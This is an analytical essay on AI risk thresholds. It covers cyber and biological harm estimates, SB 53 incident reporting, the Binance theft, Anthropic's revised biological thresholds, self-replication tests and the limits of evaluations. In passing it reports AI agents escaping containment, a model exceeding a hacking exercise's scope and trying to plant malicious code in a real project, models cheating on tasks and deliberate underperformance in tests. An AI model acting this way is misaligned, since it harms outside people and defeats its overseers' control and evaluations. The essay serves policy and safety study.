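These totals aren't directly comparable to the $1 billion in the statutes, because the estimate adds up a year of crimes, most of them small, while the statutes apply to a single incident. If a model led to 100,000 extra frauds of $20,000 each, it would add $2 billion of harm a year without any catastrophic incident. A model that created a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion attack would add only $0.5 billion in expected harm a year. It would stay under a $1 billion limit on average yearly harm, even though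 it poses the kind of risk the statutes describe.

The cybercrime figure and the statutes also count different losses. The figure includes spending on security software, which is not damage to property, and leaves out business interruptions, stolen trade secrets and deaths. The statutes count deaths and serious injuries separately from money, so an attack on hospitals could legally be catastrophic even if it caused little financial loss. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

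A model of single large events would fit the statutes better. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, examine programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. The main obstacle for attackers is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm take control without anyone clicking on anything. They conclude that if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to find such a flaw, the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. They also asked security experts and forecasters for the probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage, about the highest estimate for WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017. A risk threshold needs a probability for an event of a stated size, though the probability here comes from a small pilot survey.

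### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but they do not fill in the numbers. There have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed how often an attacker gets through every stage, and the casualties per success are hypothetical. Breach reports will eventually reveal errors in a ransomware estimate, but there are no comparable records for biological attacks.

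Even the structure of the calculation is uncertain. An attacker has to get through several stages but may have more than one way through some of them. Suppose there are three independent ways to acquire a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so an analyst who considered only one route would badly underestimate the risk.

A numerical limit would need evidence that does not yet exist:

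- **A test of the whole process.** Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge. Models already score near the maximum on some of them, and none measures the ability to deliver a weapon.
- **Estimates for the hardest stages.** Experts would have to judge how much AI raises the chance of success at acquiring, preparing and delivering an agent, where practical obstacles now stop most attackers.
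- **A shared method for collecting those estimates.** Several organisations have run relevant studies, but none has published one that covers each stage separately, states its baseline and has the acceptance of several companies.

With that evidence, analysts could run thousands of simulations with different plausible values for each stage. The proposed trigger would apply if the 90th percentile of the results reached a level chosen beforehand, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success, and if the gains came from the hardest stages. The scenarios behind this proposal involve mass casualties, far more than the 50 people in the statutes, so a model might help someone kill 200 people without reaching the trigger.

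Anterola and colleagues were right to leave out the number for biology. They could have assumed values for it, as they did for phishing, and the result would have looked just as precise.

### Bayesian networks as an answer to sparse data

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks as another way to estimate risk when there is little data. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the factors that influence an outcome. Each factor is a node with a few possible states, each with a probability, and an arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second.

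Their example is phishing, where the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. That depends partly on how well AI writes the message and how well the company's filter works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a convincing message has a 20% chance of passing the filter and a 50% chance of being opened if it does, or 10% overall. For a clumsy message, both chances are 10%, or 1% overall. If one message in ten is convincing, employees open 1.9% of all messages sent. If AI raises the convincing share to eight in ten, they open 8.2%. Analysts could then improve the filter in the model and see how much of the increase disappears.

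Where records are missing, analysts start the network from expert judgement and weight it as though the experts had seen a certain number of cases. Suppose experts think that 20% of employees would open a certain kind of message, and the analysts treat this as equal to observing 40 employees, eight of whom opened it. A trial then finds that 72 of 160 employees open it. In the simplest case, the new estimate is (8 + 72) / (40 + 160), or 40%. If the analysts had given the experts' estimate a weight of 400 observations, the same trial would have raised it only to about 27%.

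This method uses thin evidence honestly, because an outsider can see how much of an estimate comes from opinion and object to the weight given to it. The estimate can also change as incidents and test results come in. Jackson and colleagues cite the method's use for ship collisions and ecological damage, where records are also scarce. But the method depends on what the experts know, and if they are all wrong about attacks that have never happened, no data will correct them. Biology has this problem under both this method and the simpler product.

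Even for cyber risks, the network is far from ready to use. Jackson and colleagues did not build a full one or propose a final threshold, and they note that no standard way exists to turn a model's test score into a probability for a node. Somebody would also have to keep revising the network as attackers and defenders changed their methods. Security companies, whose reports are an important source of baseline figures, may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against. If a good network showed that a release would raise the share of opened messages from 1.9% to 8.2%, officials would still have to decide whether that increase was too much.

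## The case for watching use and incidents instead of capabilities

Officials could track how people use AI, who misuses it and what goes wrong, instead of estimating in advance how attackers, defenders and ordinary users will behave. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies but stayed under human control.

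Narayanan and Kapoor reject AGI as a trigger altogether. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, also from 2025, they write that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event". The builders of the atomic bomb knew they had succeeded when it exploded, but no comparable event marks the arrival of AGI. Its effects would depend on what people did with it afterwards.

They are also wary of tests in general. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

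### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. A model's power can change while its capability stays the same, depending on what people connect it to and let it do. Suppose one company uses a model to draft payments for a clerk to approve, and another lets the same model send the money itself. The model would get the same test scores at both companies, but only the second could lose its savings before anyone reviewed the payments. A regulator who cares about power would ask which accounts and tools a model can reach, and how quickly someone can cut it off.

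The same reasoning applies to misuse. A criminal who uses AI for phishing may ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

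July's break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for this account. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, so their capability gave them power nobody had granted. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the containment was weak and the monitoring slow. But a developer still has to know how strong to make the containment, and that depends on what the agents can do.

### Slow adoption, and attackers who skip it

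Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products on it and people have to change how they work. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and clear gains in productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines. Counting users can make adoption look further along than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

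Slow adoption would give officials time to notice problems while they were small. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that AI's effects may start gradually and then accelerate, so a slow start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because defenders can't safely slow down while attackers speed up.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers are an exception to slow adoption, because they can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

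Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at this for years and anyone can download them, yet they became a core defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The comparison is encouraging for large software companies but less so for schools, hospitals and power grids, which they agree are "at real risk".

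They propose building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They think governments have underinvested in these measures because the measures require new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for relying on resilience, since the same governments would have to provide it.

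### What developers must report in California

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the first three below, and Goodwin describes the last:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
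- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language, and state whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the copy of the bill published by Sidley. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

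The first three kinds of incident count only if somebody has already been harmed. If a developer discovered that thieves had copied a model's weights, this rule would not require a report unless the theft had already led to death, injury or catastrophic damage. Nobody can take back a stolen model, and a warning would be most useful before anyone had used it. Only the deception category can cover a near miss, and the developer has to judge whether the risk has "materially" increased.

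No figures from the first year of reporting appear to be public. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how to triage incident information among the choices California faced. They also note that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such events may fall outside the law's definition if nobody was hurt, so a low count in 2027 would not show that little had gone wrong.

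### Banned accounts, usage data and news reports

Developers can detect some misuse long before it becomes an incident by examining activity on their own services, and they can close the accounts involved. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts that used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). That is a more useful warning than a report after an attack. But some of those users may have been legitimate researchers, so the bans alone don't show how many people meant harm.

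The number of bans is also a poor measure of misuse. Suppose 200 people abuse a service every year. If the developer catches a quarter of them one year and half the next, bans rise from 50 to 100 although misuse has not changed. To interpret the figures, outsiders would need to know how the developer searches for misuse and how much it probably misses. The figures also leave out misuse of models that people download and run on their own computers, because those users have no account to ban.

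Usage data can show where AI is gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring how intensively people use AI, whether it assists workers or replaces them, and how serious its mistakes could be. A regulator could also ask how many businesses let AI agents spend money or change records without approval. A sharp rise would be a reason for closer scrutiny even if no new model had appeared.

News reports are the easiest evidence to collect but among the least reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the AI Incident Database reflects journalists' choices about what to cover, and that researchers know very little about how attackers actually use AI. The OECD runs a similar monitor. One entry, OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), is about AI that prevented crime. The AI-generated summary of another, OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto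 Thefts in 2026* (2026), credits AI with enabling thefts of over $600 million but doesn't estimate how much the thieves would have taken without it.

### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. American investigators blamed a North Korean group, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

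Commentators brought up AI before Binance had explained how the thieves got in. The day after the theft, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted a commentator who saw the theft as a sign of many AI attacks to come. On 3 November, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now", and *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) presented his remark as blaming AI for the breach.

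Binance published its own account the same day. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, describes how the hack began. In June an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on Binance's digital wallets. In September they posed as recruiters and gave another engineer a job-interview exercise that contained malicious code.

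The hackers used that engineer's computer to reach further into the company. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them get into two more engineers' computers, according to Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal said "none of it required a model" about the other steps, which relied on familiar methods such as the fake recruiter, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad.

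AI's contribution is hard to isolate even with this much detail. In June, the coding tool was only bait, and another popular program might have worked as well. The fake recruiters shared personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust, and Landymore notes that it is unclear whether AI produced them. The internal tool played a part, but the public accounts don't establish whether the hackers could have reached the same computers without it. Someone compiling a list of incidents could therefore record that the theft involved AI, but would have to enter "unknown" for whether AI made it possible.

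The loss was more than six times the $1 billion threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the theft probably does not count as a critical safety incident. The law requires that a model materially contributed to the harm, which would be hard to show because people appear to have directed the attack. The law also makes the model's developer responsible for reporting, but most of the evidence would be on Binance's computers.

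The case supports the distinction between capability and power, because Binance probably would not have foreseen the danger by testing the internal tool's hacking skill. Tighter limits on what the tool and its users could access might have helped more. The case also gives a reason to expect late incident reports. Segal points out that an employee who runs malicious code during a job interview must admit to job-hunting to report it, though he has no evidence that this delayed anyone at Binance.

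### Harms that cannot wait for an incident

Incident data arrive after at least some of the harm. That delay is tolerable for fraud, where the first thousand cases can help protect the next million people, but not for an engineered pandemic. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 5% every year, there would still be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of no attack in ten years.

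Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience does not have to wait for an incident. Governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials now, and these defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, takes catastrophic misuse seriously but also prefers resilience, because she thinks strict limits on who can have powerful models would be ineffective and damage freedom.

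The reply makes a convincing case for building defences early, but defenders still have to decide which to build first. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models trail the most advanced ones by only a few months, so holding back a release gives defenders little time. A hospital can use those months well only if someone has tested the model and warned the hospital what kind of attack to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 essay that voluntary testing before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare. Incident data could then show whether the tests had covered the right risks.

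Models used only inside companies leave few public traces, which matters most if AI begins to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this will happen within two to ten years and argues that it would overturn the "normal technology" argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this but want early warning systems for self-improvement. SB 53 provides a limited one. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The text reproduced by Counsel Stack restricts these summaries to officials with a specific need to know, so outside researchers cannot check them.

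## Whether two assessors can agree that a threshold has been crossed

Most thresholds for dangerous capabilities depend on words of degree such as "significant", and two biologists who accept the same test results can disagree about whether a model's help is significant. A state official who reads a developer's summary of its internal risks therefore needs to know what the company means by "below the threshold". These thresholds still look easier to apply than "AGI", because assessors don't first have to decide whether memory matters more than mathematics.

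### What "significantly" and "basic" leave open

The threshold for known types of weapon in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds". Suppose a model raises the chance that a group of such people succeeds from 1% to 3%. One assessor could call that significant because the chance has tripled, while another could disagree because 97 groups in 100 would still fail. OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help leaves room for the same disagreement.

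The description of the people is almost as loose. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which covers both an astronomer and a microbiologist. The microbiologist already knows how to work in a laboratory and might get much further with the same advice. Two trials of the same model could therefore give opposite results if one recruited astronomers and the other microbiologists. OpenAI asks for "relevant" training, which narrows the group, but someone still has to decide which training is relevant.

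Individual test scores are much less open to dispute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a mark of "notable capability" for each automated biology test. The mark was 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.77 and 0.89. The mark was the experts' average of 0.221 on a set of virology questions, and the model scored 0.47. Anyone can check which marks the model passed. But none of the marks is the threshold, so an assessor still has to judge whether two passes and a near miss mean the threshold has been crossed.

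Even a clear score may need interpreting. On one test, Opus 4.8 did far better than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers the more capable model overall. Anthropic attributed the gap mainly to a grading script that penalised Mythos Preview for a reasonable approach. That may well be right, but an outsider would need to see Mythos Preview's answers to confirm it.

This vagueness is less serious than that of "AGI", because the dispute is only about how much help is too much. Better trials can narrow the range of plausible answers, and a committee can set a number.

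### Anthropic's biological thresholds from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic first met the problem with its threshold for known weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic called this "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

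In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

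The ambiguity did little harm to Anthropic's own precautions, because the company could add safeguards while it was unsure. It did more harm to Anthropic's hope that crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, because an uncertain result is a weak argument for asking competitors to accept new burdens.

Bello reports that Anthropic conceded in April, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that the model met the existing wording of the threshold for novel weapons "under a very literal reading", though not its intent. The company replaced the wording on 26 May. The table compares the text in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) with the text that has applied since then.

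| Part of the threshold | Wording in April 2026 | Wording since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of help | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| Who gets the help | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team" |
| What the help achieves | "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist |
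| Harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Two days later Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 system card, its first under the new wording. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly by comparing it with Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. Because Opus 4.8 looked no more capable than Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran only automated tests and held no trials with human participants.

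Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed either threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again found that its model was below the threshold. Its evidence included exercises in which people worked with the model on problems involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

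- Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how novel a small variation on existing work was.

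Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours that participants mentioned. Most people would call that significant help with the exercise, so the results fit "significantly help" quite well. They fit "functionally substitute" badly, because a specialist whose best plans scored 3 out of 10 for feasibility would be a poor substitute for a world leader in the field. However, neither exercise involved building a weapon.

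### Clarification or a lower standard of caution

Anthropic describes the May change as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and believes that its earlier arguments for "not crossed" would work equally well under the new wording. Its assessment of Mythos Preview supports this. Anthropic had put that model below the old threshold because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. A team would want a leading specialist to be good at these things, so the company already seems to have been asking whether a model could replace one.

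The change also made some parts of the threshold easier to meet. The required harm fell to the level of COVID-19, and a well-resourced team needs less help from a model than a moderately resourced one does. Anthropic also stood to save little in direct costs, since crossing the threshold would mainly have required it to extend existing protections to more uses. It had a stronger reason not to declare a threshold crossed under the policy it abandoned in February. GovAI explains that crossing a higher threshold could then have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

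Critics can reply that Anthropic changed the threshold's wording a month after conceding that a model had met the original version. Bello quotes the French non-profit CeSIA, which concludes that a safety floor that "each lab can move on its own isn't a floor". The timing looks bad, but it can't on its own show whether the standard itself changed, because a company would also rewrite a badly worded threshold soon after noticing the fault.

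The change in how the threshold treats experts is better evidence. Under the old wording, a model could cross the threshold by making a team that already had expert support much faster or more likely to succeed, whereas the new wording requires it to take the place of someone the team lacks. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 card that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. That uncertainty directly affects whether the model crosses the old threshold, but it matters much less for the new one.

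Anthropic's defence also addresses only one of the two conditions for the wordings to be equivalent. Its statement about past arguments covers whether any model below the old threshold is also below the new one, but not whether any model above the old threshold is also above the new one. Mythos 5 is the obvious test of the second condition, because a model that can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" comes very close to meeting the old wording. Only the required scale of harm might have kept it below the old threshold.

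"Clarification" is therefore a fair description of the new wording for the models Anthropic had judged before May, but the change probably altered the answer for Mythos 5, or at least made "not crossed" much easier to defend. Anthropic may have meant the narrower standard all along, but outsiders could rely only on the published wording, which changed. The company could make future revisions easier to trust by judging the next model or two under both wordings and publishing both verdicts.

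### Agreement on the verdict without agreement on the line

Some outsiders have agreed with Anthropic's verdicts. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the previous model. But both relied on evidence that Anthropic had collected and chosen to publish. The review found that this evidence may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

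Two assessors can agree that a model is below a threshold while disagreeing about where the threshold is. Mowshowitz wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold", which Anthropic did not specify in its published results for Mythos 5.2. One assessor might set the threshold at a feasibility score of 5 out of 10, and another at 8. Both would place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, but they would disagree about a later model that scored 6.

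*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that requiring a model to be able to support a complete weapons project also biases assessors towards answering "not crossed", because any missing skill is a reason to give that answer. The essay proposes intermediate levels, each triggered by margins set in advance. Partial evidence would then count in favour of stronger precautions, and a company that wanted to carry on as before would have to justify doing so.

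For example, a company could commit to outside review once graders' estimate of the time saved passed 20 working days, or once any plan scored 5 for feasibility. Both numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company would choose them before it knew its next model's results, and two assessors with those results would agree on whether the model had crossed either threshold.

### One pair of models and two red lines

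Outside researchers, like companies judging themselves, can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that one model from Meta and one from Alibaba had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same models in 2025 and found that neither had crossed, according to Bello. The two groups used "red line" for different things, so their verdicts do not necessarily contradict each other.

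The Fudan researchers asked whether a model could produce a separate, working copy of itself without human help. Shanghai AI Laboratory set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Its framework considers where a model operates and the source of the threat, as well as the model's abilities. A model could therefore copy itself in a laboratory without crossing the Shanghai red line if the wider danger looked tolerable.

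The result also depends on the test's set-up. The Fudan researchers placed each model in a harness that let it plan and use tools, and Meta and Alibaba had already published the models' weights. The same model could have a lower success rate in a test with a weaker harness or more obstacles. Neither result would be wrong, because the two tests would measure what the model could do under different conditions.

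Last, assessors can differ on how often a model has to succeed. In the Fudan study, the Meta model succeeded in 50% of trials and the Alibaba model in 90%. If one success is enough, both models crossed the threshold. If a model has to succeed in 80% of trials, only Alibaba's did, and if it has to succeed every time, neither did. An ability that works half the time is worrying if a model can keep trying unnoticed, and less so if the first failure alerts someone.

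The Fudan result is good evidence that the basic ability existed in 2024, and the Shanghai result is not a reason to doubt that. But the Shanghai team's broader definition is more useful for judging whether the ability was dangerous at that point. A regulator who read only the two headlines would miss this distinction. Each group could have prevented the confusion by also publishing its conclusion under the other's definition.

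### Who should decide

At present, the developer decides whether a threshold has been crossed. It has the most access, including to unreleased models, versions without safeguards and records of internal use, and it can delay a release or restrict a model the same day. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on risk assessments, and the board approves changes to the policy. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway.

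These checks are useful, but they all depend on people with responsibilities to the company. GovAI compares the arrangement to Anthropic "grading its own homework". Competition adds to the pressure on these people. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. The report ranked Anthropic first, with a grade of C+.

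An outside reviewer has less reason to want a particular answer, but usually sees only what the developer shares. For example, METR assessed Mythos 5.2's research abilities with access to the model and some company information, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. When Anthropic revised part of an earlier risk report during a review, METR published both its original and updated reviews, so readers could see what had changed. The review of Mythos 5.1 found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party for a preliminary biology assessment before release.

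Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but crossing the biological threshold does not by itself require one. Reviewers would see an almost complete report and could publish their disagreements, but they could not block a release. Because they have 30 days to comment, they might report their findings after the company had acted.

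A standards body could at least give companies the same definitions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, has already published a brief on an emerging consensus about a core biological threshold and the evidence for deciding that a model has met it.

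Such a body could compare evidence from several companies, which no single developer can do. But without legal powers it could enforce only what its members had agreed to, and a company that disliked a verdict could leave. The founders would also be setting the standard for their own models. They could reduce this conflict of interest by giving independent experts control of the standard's wording and the verdicts, and by requiring a long notice period before any change took effect.

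Of the possible assessors, only governments can compel a developer to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing. Most governments have not taken on the job of judging whether a threshold has been crossed. The state and international laws that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares generally require developers to identify their own models' dangerous capabilities. The European Commission is an exception because it now has the power to evaluate models.

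Finland and Norway have called for an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a threshold, which would give them a way to respond together. Bello points out that states cannot act on a crossing they don't know about. Developers would have to report models they use only internally, or the institution would need inspectors with access to those models. Governments can also change which systems their rules cover. China's 2023 draft rules included unreleased systems, but Bello notes that the final version exempted them.

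Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. That is the right division of work. Developers would supply the evidence, because nobody else has all of it. Independent assessors would apply a threshold whose wording the developer could not change on its own, and a government would ensure that the assessors had access and that their verdict had consequences.

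A standards body or government could test whether assessors agree by giving the same evidence to several teams, keeping them apart, and publishing how often they reached the same verdict. If two assessors each put nine models in ten below a threshold, they would agree on 82% of models (0.9² + 0.1²) even if their judgements were unrelated. A useful test would therefore concentrate on models near the threshold, such as Mythos 5.

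## Whether a test can show that a capability is absent

Several teams of assessors could agree that a model is below a threshold and all be wrong, if the model would have passed their test under better conditions. A success is strong evidence of a capability, because a model that breaks into a well-defended network even once has shown that it can. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time, or it may have deliberately underperformed, so a failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

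Successes need some checking too, since models sometimes cheat. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that several people review any run in which a model may have passed without doing the task properly. Reviewers can usually tell whether it cheated by reading the record of the run, but they can't learn from a record what a failing model would have done with a better prompt.

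### What sixty failures prove

Evaluators often give a model several attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty failures in a row are therefore compatible with a success rate of 5%. Evaluators would need about 300 failures to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

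A 5% success rate may be enough for an attacker, because someone who can try 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts are often not independent, which weakens the bound. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. Of the tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always passes or always fails a given task, six failures on each of ten tasks count as ten observations instead of 60, and the upper bound is about 26%.

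The bound also applies only to the task and set-up tested. A model that fails 60 times to break into one simulated network might do better against another network or with different tools, and more runs of the same test wouldn't reveal this.

Small samples can also miss rare behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most severe case it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. If such an attack had a 1-in-43 chance in each run, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have a 79% chance of missing it.

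### Elicitation and Astra's two scores

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games show how much elicitation can matter. ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

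| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is just as striking within each row. Astra was the same in every run. With the standard harness, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it.

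An evaluator who used only the standard harness at low effort would have seen a score of 17.5% and might have concluded that Astra was poor at unfamiliar problems. Spending more money would not necessarily have corrected that mistake. At maximum effort, the standard runs cost $26,098, compared with $17,332 for the runs with OpenAI's features.

The harness software preserved Astra's reasoning but didn't solve the games for it, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right to credit the software for the higher score. ARC Prize has a good reason to report both results, because a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models. The higher score is more relevant to an assessment of danger, since someone who wanted to misuse a model would use whatever features made it work best.

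OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, describe its capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different software might bring out abilities the testers didn't see.

Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. AISI therefore turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests when it tested Mythos 5. This was a sound way to elicit the model's capabilities, but AISI had also left internet access on, so the model could reach people outside the test.

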